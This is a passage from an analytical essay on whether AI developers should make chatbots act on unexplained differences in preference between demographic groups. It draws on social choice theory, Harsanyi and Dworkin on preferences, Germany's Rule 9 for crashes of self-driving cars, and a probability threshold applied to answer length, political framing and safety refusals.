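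To test the criteria, they had 297 new participants and 685 returning ones rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. In both groups, the answer that better met the criteria won a little over 60% of comparisons. The full and core versions predicted these choices about equally well, so removing the conflicting criteria made little difference to average accuracy. That average could hide worse predictions for a minority.

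When scoring answers with the full version, the researchers multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average therefore counts as much as one that a single person writes and rates 10. This lets unusual views affect the score, but it also gives a lot of weight to one person's passing opinion.

Hitzig and colleagues suggest that researchers could report separate results for subgroups where people are divided. That would be difficult for any single prompt because, on average, about 17 people rated each criterion's prompt, so a group making up 10% of participants would contribute fewer than two raters. An analyst would have to combine many prompts, for example by checking whether older participants generally give higher ratings to criteria that ask the model to stay neutral.

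## Should a model's behaviour follow a difference nobody can explain?

A model trained on group differences will learn them regardless of their cause, so developers have to decide which ones it should learn. Suppose 65% of older participants prefer answer style A, compared with 45% of everyone else, and nobody knows why. A developer could give older users A, give everyone the same style, or let each user choose. Better data would help with this decision, but the decision also depends on whose wishes should count, which can't be settled with data.

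### Reasons to follow it

People don't normally have to justify a preference before it counts. A customer can order tea without explaining why they prefer it to coffee. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, calls preferences "unreasoned" when people form them with little or no deliberation. People learn these preferences largely unconsciously, by repeating what has worked for them and avoiding what hasn't. Older users may have learned that style A is easier to follow, even if none of them could say so in a survey.

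The same process can go wrong, as when someone dislikes a new acquaintance whose accent resembles that of a bad teacher. But majorities form their preferences in the same way, so this is no reason to trust theirs more.

Voters in elections also don't have to give reasons for their votes to count. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) recommend that developers learn from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. One standard requirement in that field is anonymity, which means that the result must stay the same if two voters swap ballots. A rule that gave less weight to voters who couldn't explain their votes would violate this requirement.

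However, anonymity gives older people an equal say in a single outcome for everybody, not an outcome of their own. An election is also a decision in itself, whereas a preference dataset is a sample that developers use to guess, perhaps wrongly, what millions of other people want. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether the norms of democratic voting apply to AI feedback at all.

A better argument for following the difference is that demanding explanations can be unfair. If 90% of participants prefer A, developers usually train on that preference without asking what caused it. If they then demand an explanation before accommodating the other 10%, the majority gets its way by default while the minority waits for research that may never happen. Conitzer and colleagues raise a related worry, that developers who "correct" feedback for supposed biases could use the corrections to remove inconvenient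 opinions.

Developers can reasonably ask for more data about a small group, because its results are noisier. That is different from asking the group to explain its preferences when the developers never required the majority to do so.

*The Relativistic Car* (Pölzler, 2021) considers a more radical argument for moral questions. If the designers of a self-driving car assume that right and wrong depend on a society's moral beliefs, then designers in Peru would need to show only that most Peruvians believe cars should favour women. The cause of that belief would be irrelevant. Pölzler thinks the idea deserves attention but doesn't claim that relativism is true. Even a relativist needs evidence of what people believe, which forced choices between two victims may not provide. The argument also does little for subgroups, because the society's dominant belief would prevail whether or not anyone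 could explain a minority's view.

### Reasons not to follow it

The difference may be an artifact of chance, recruitment or wording, in which case a developer who follows it will give older people something they don't want. The usual alternative is the pooled preference, which can have the same problems because it comes from the same volunteers answering the same questions. But the pooled figure is generally less uncertain, because it comes from more people and online samples tend to describe the public as a whole better than they describe subgroups.

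People may also reject what their own choices imply. Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. A patient with pneumonia may ask for the wrong medicine, but their informed preference is for the one that works. Similarly, most of Bigman and Gray's participants saved women over men when they had to choose, but nearly all preferred equal treatment when that was an option.

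The danger is that developers will override people's choices by claiming to know what those people would want on reflection. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether such "true" values correspond to anything real. Harsanyi accepts the person's own considered judgement, even when it is surprising. Freud, for example, refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly.

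A developer could describe the proposed behaviour to members of the group and ask whether they want it. Someone might like short answers but object to a chatbot that shortens its answers because of their age. The original votes can't reveal that objection, because participants only compared two answers.

Acting on a label also treats individuals as typical of their group, which is the ecological fallacy. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, warn that steering a model by broadly defined attributes risks stereotyping the people behind them. The defence of using the label is that a developer has to give a new user some answer, and the group's average may be a better guess than the overall average. In the example, giving older users A suits 65% of them instead of 35%. This is a good defence if users can see the guess and easily correct it, but not if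 they never find out that their age changed the answer.

### Preferences about other people

Some preferences concern how a model should treat other people. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reviews a long debate over whether such preferences should count. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an intolerant majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If a government added up everyone's satisfaction, it might decide to remove the minority.

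Chang points out that enough intolerant people can produce this result without unusually intense hatred. Suppose each intolerant person gains 1 unit of satisfaction and each victim loses 1,000. Removal raises the total once there are more than 1,000 intolerant people per victim. Counting the intolerant preference at a tenth of its strength only increases that threshold to 10,000, and a popular chatbot has enough users to reach either figure. Excluding the preference altogether is the only way to rule out the result.

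The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed "input filters", which remove certain kinds of preference before the rest are added up. He called this laundering preferences. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested removing external preferences, which are about what other people get, and counting only personal preferences, which are about what someone gets for themselves. A white applicant who wants a law school to exclude black students has a personal preference if the reason is to improve their own chances, and an external one if the reason is contempt for black people. Dworkin wanted to ensure that nobody's prospects depend on how much others respect them.

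H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, objected that this undercounts the people who hold external preferences. Chang agrees that Dworkin's main argument, which describes external preferences as "double counting", assumes what it should prove, but still adopts the distinction.

Dworkin's filter would remove a lot of preference data. In DICES, raters judged conversations that other people had held with a chatbot, so many of the safety ratings reflect views about how a chatbot should treat others. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, would exclude fewer preferences. He counted people's concern for others among their personal preferences and excluded clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice. His approach suits AI developers better, because they would want to keep a rater's worry about a chatbot that encourages self-harm but discard a wish to see strangers humiliated.

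These filters often depend on why people want something, so they are hard to apply to unexplained differences. Suppose participants in one region prefer answers that leave out a local minority's point of view. They may like shorter answers, or they may dislike the minority, and the votes would look the same either way. A missing explanation therefore matters more when a preference affects other people than when it affects only the answers that the person receives.

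### Germany's rule for unavoidable crashes

Germany declined to build a widely shared preference about whom to spare into its rules for self-driving cars. Rule 9 of the report by its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) prohibits cars from distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The transport minister appointed the commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car company executives and a bishop.

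The commission's reasoning begins with human dignity. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so would treat them as mere instruments. The commission concluded that cars must not offset one person's life against another's. But it allowed that programming cars to minimise the number of injuries might be justifiable if this reduced every road user's risk equally. People don't know in advance whether they will be victims, so everyone would have reason to accept the policy, as they might accept a vaccine that harms a few but protects nearly everyone. The members couldn't fully agree on how far this reasoning goes.

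A preference for women would fail this test because it would lower women's risk by raising men's. Age is a harder case, since everyone who is old was once young. But a rule introduced today would raise the risk for people who are already old and never benefited from it when they were young.

The commission reported the year before the Moral Machine's results came out, so it wasn't responding to them. The German parliament still included the ban in its 2021 law on autonomous driving, more than two years after the results were published. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that the law doesn't define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may take into account that a pedestrian is crossing illegally. According to the law firm CMS's guide, *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, the law doesn't explicitly forbid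 comparing numbers of people.

Awad and colleagues say that Rule 9 clearly clashes with the strong preference for sparing the young, but they don't conclude that Germany should change it. In their view, the public's preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". Policymakers still need to know them, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they dislike. A government that gives children no special status will have to explain why and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

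The preference for the young was among the three strongest in the Moral Machine's worldwide results, but it was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. Germany's case against acting on this preference rests on human dignity, not on doubt that the preference exists. Evidence that a difference is real may therefore not be enough to justify following it. Germany's rule may also be closer to people's considered views than the Moral Machine's main result suggests, since most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment for both age and gender.

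### How the voting rule changes a small group's influence

Developers who count an unexplained preference still have to choose how to combine it with everyone else's. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

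The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes. A then beats B by 12 to 11. The ranked pairs method compares two options at a time. Here majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the method ignores the narrowest majority (A over B), and B wins.

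Suppose the two voters in the last row are a small group whose ranking nobody can explain. Without them, B would win the Borda count by 22 points to C's 21. Their votes change the winner under the Borda count but not under the other two methods. Standard reward-model training ranks answers by the Borda count, so a developer can give a small group decisive influence without considering whether the group should have it.

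An analyst can also remove a difference without meaning to. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, used the choices of 51,122 Moral Machine players to estimate support for six moral principles, such as saving the most human lives. They then simulated a 100-member parliament, with seats for each principle in proportion to its support. They left out gender, fitness and social status because none of the six principles distinguishes between people on those grounds. The Southern cluster's unexplained preference for women and fit people therefore couldn't affect the parliament.

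One of Kuilman and colleagues' principles favours saving the most years of life. They assumed that children are 10, seniors are 60 and everyone lives to 85, so one child counts as much as three seniors. If they had assumed that seniors are 75, a child would count as much as seven or eight. They conclude that the results depend heavily on how analysts formulate the principles, and they urge caution.

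Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups with deep disagreements could also have separate AI systems, and they cite the Moral Machine as evidence of cultural variation. Its country clusters would be a weak basis for separate systems, since nobody has retested them with representative samples. Developers could instead collect feedback first and then group people who gave similar answers, whatever their age. Either way, separate systems might divide people unnecessarily or conflict with one another.

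### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a single model to reflect people's different values. An unexplained difference has a different significance under each.

Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if a significant share of people would agree with it. A developer needs to know that a group holds a view, but not why it does, and overestimating the view's popularity does limited damage. The approach can still create false balance, and it doesn't work for preferences about style, since an answer can't be both brief and thorough. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to cover several perspectives. The four works on Overton pluralism that met the criteria for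 Wu and Bodhwani's comparison all looked at a population as a whole, and none tested whether a model covered the views of a particular subgroup.

Steerable pluralism means adapting to a specified value, perspective or group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes personalisation to one user's values. If a user asks for answers that draw on their religion, the developer doesn't need to know whether other people of the same age or country want the same, or why. But a model that infers the user's wishes from their age relies entirely on the unexplained difference between age groups.

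Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. This suits a model that simulates survey participants, because it should reproduce a real difference even if nobody can explain it. However, it will also reproduce artifacts. Distributional pluralism serves individuals poorly. If 70% of a group prefer A and the model gives A 70% of the time, it will suit 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them, whereas always giving A would suit 70%. Sorensen and colleagues add that the model would often express harmful opinions if they were common, and that someone has to decide which population to match.

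### A rule for deciding

A developer can weigh the chance of being right against the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a difference is real and that the group would endorse a model acting on it. Following the difference is worthwhile on average if

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

where the benefit is what people gain if the difference is real and endorsed, and the harm is what they lose if it isn't. Rearranging gives

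p > harm / (benefit + harm)

p must exceed 80% if the harm is four times the benefit, but only 20% if the harm is a quarter of the benefit.

A statistically significant difference can have a p well below 95%. Suppose a developer tests 100 differences, of which 25 are due to something other than chance. With a 5% threshold and enough data to detect 80% of those 25, the developer would find about 20 of them, plus about four differences that are due to chance. A significant difference then has about an 84% probability of not being due to chance. If there is also a 75% probability that recruitment and wording didn't produce it, and an 80% probability that the group would endorse acting on it, p is 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.80, or about 50%.

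The benefit must also include the effect on group members who don't share the typical preference. If 60% of older users gain 1 unit each from shorter answers and the other 40% lose 1 unit each, the net benefit is 0.2 units per user. If the 40% lose 2 units each instead, the net benefit is −0.2, and the developer shouldn't make the change, even if the difference is certain.

### Answer length, political framing and refusals

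The table applies the rule to four changes a developer might consider. The ratios are rough judgements, and another developer could defend different ones.

| Proposed change | Harm relative to benefit | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers to casual questions for older users | A quarter | 20% |
| Political answers that lean towards a region's typical view | 4 times | 80% |
| Avoiding replies that one ethnic group finds especially offensive | A quarter | 20% |
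| Fewer safety refusals for a group that objects less | 19 times | 95% |

Suppose older participants prefer shorter answers, for unknown reasons. Giving older users shorter answers will save them time in every conversation if the preference is real, and if it isn't, they can ask for more detail in one extra message. A 50% chance that the preference is real is easily enough to justify the change. But shorter answers do more harm when users can't tell what is missing. Someone who asks whether they can combine two medicines may not realise that a short answer left out a warning, so the developer should shorten explanations without cutting warnings.

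Suppose participants in one region prefer answers on immigration that are sympathetic to one side. If the chatbot gave everyone in the region such answers, it could mislead people there, many of whom wouldn't notice. If the answers also influenced opinion, the next round of data would show a larger regional gap, which the developer might mistake for confirmation of the original difference.

A p of 50% is well below the 80% needed here. Endorsement is especially doubtful because people can enjoy a sympathetic answer without wanting a chatbot to adjust its politics to where they live. The difference could still be useful, because people in the region may raise a consideration that the chatbot should mention to everyone. The difference has no bearing on factual questions, such as how many immigrants arrived last year.

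For safety, it matters whether following a difference would make the model more or less cautious. Black raters in the DICES dataset were about twice as likely as White raters to call the chatbot's reply about "the lynching tree" unsafe. That difference has an obvious explanation, but a developer wouldn't need one to act. Following the Black raters' judgement would spare people a deeply offensive reply, and if the difference were a fluke, a few users would miss out on a tasteless exchange.

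Relaxing refusals requires much stronger evidence. Older raters in DICES called fewer conversations unsafe, but if that difference were an artifact, a chatbot that refused older users less often could injure people, some of whom might never have used it. Older users can decide for themselves whether to read crude jokes, but they can't consent for their neighbours to the risk from instructions for making poison. No value of p would be high enough to justify relaxing refusals for such instructions. Younger people could also claim to be older to get around the restrictions.

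Extra caution can be harmful too. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide or drug doses may leave someone without help, so making it refuse more often on those subjects may also require a high p.

### Asking users, offering settings and gathering data

Developers often have options besides following or ignoring a difference. For answer length, they can ask the user. A new user's stated preference for short answers is better evidence of what they want than their age is, though asking briefly interrupts them. Asking works less well when people can't easily predict what they will want, such as how a chatbot should respond if they mention self-harm.

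Users can choose their answer length in a setting without being interrupted, but many never change settings, so the default still matters. Suppose 60% of older users prefer short answers, the rest prefer long ones, and 30% of those who dislike the default change it. Then 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 72% of them get the length they prefer if the default is short, compared with 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58% if it is long. The developer therefore still benefits from knowing whether the group difference is real.

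User settings are suitable when the consequences fall mainly on the person who chooses. A political setting could let users request the best case for a particular side, which is more transparent than slanting answers based on where they live. No setting should let users decide how much danger to create for other people.

Gathering more data is most valuable when a lot depends on the answer. Suppose p is 50%, the benefit is 1 unit per user and the harm is 4. The developer shouldn't follow the difference yet. A study that settled the question would have a 50% chance of showing that the developer should follow it, for an average gain of 0.5 units per user. Across a million users, that gain could easily justify a study with a thousand participants.

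But a study can't settle the question if it recruits from the same platform and repeats the same wording. A useful study also needs to ask whether people endorse the proposed behaviour. For low-risk changes, such as to answer length, a developer could give shorter answers to a random half of older users and see how often each half asks for more detail or changes the setting.

### What the rule leaves out

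The rule does not account for absolute prohibitions. Under Germany's Rule 9, for example, a car may not favour the young even if the developer is 99% sure that people want it to. A developer therefore has to decide whether a model may act on a preference at all before estimating p.

The rule also adds up benefits and harms without considering who receives them. A small convenience for many people can outweigh a serious injury to a few, the same problem as in Williams's example of the intolerant majority. Developers could reduce this risk by rejecting any change that harms one group beyond a set limit, even if the total benefit exceeds the total harm.

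Errors can also accumulate. Suppose a developer follows 50 differences between older and younger users, each with a p of 25% and a threshold of 20%. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but about 37 of the 50 will be mistakes. Older users may tolerate one answer that is too short, but not a chatbot whose behaviour is based on dozens of false assumptions about them.

A developer choosing these numbers who finds a group's preference inconvenient can exaggerate the harm of following it or underestimate p. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes alignment as partly about finding fair principles for incorporating people's different values. One such principle would be to set the threshold for each kind of behaviour before seeing which groups differ, and to apply it to the majority's unexplained preferences too.
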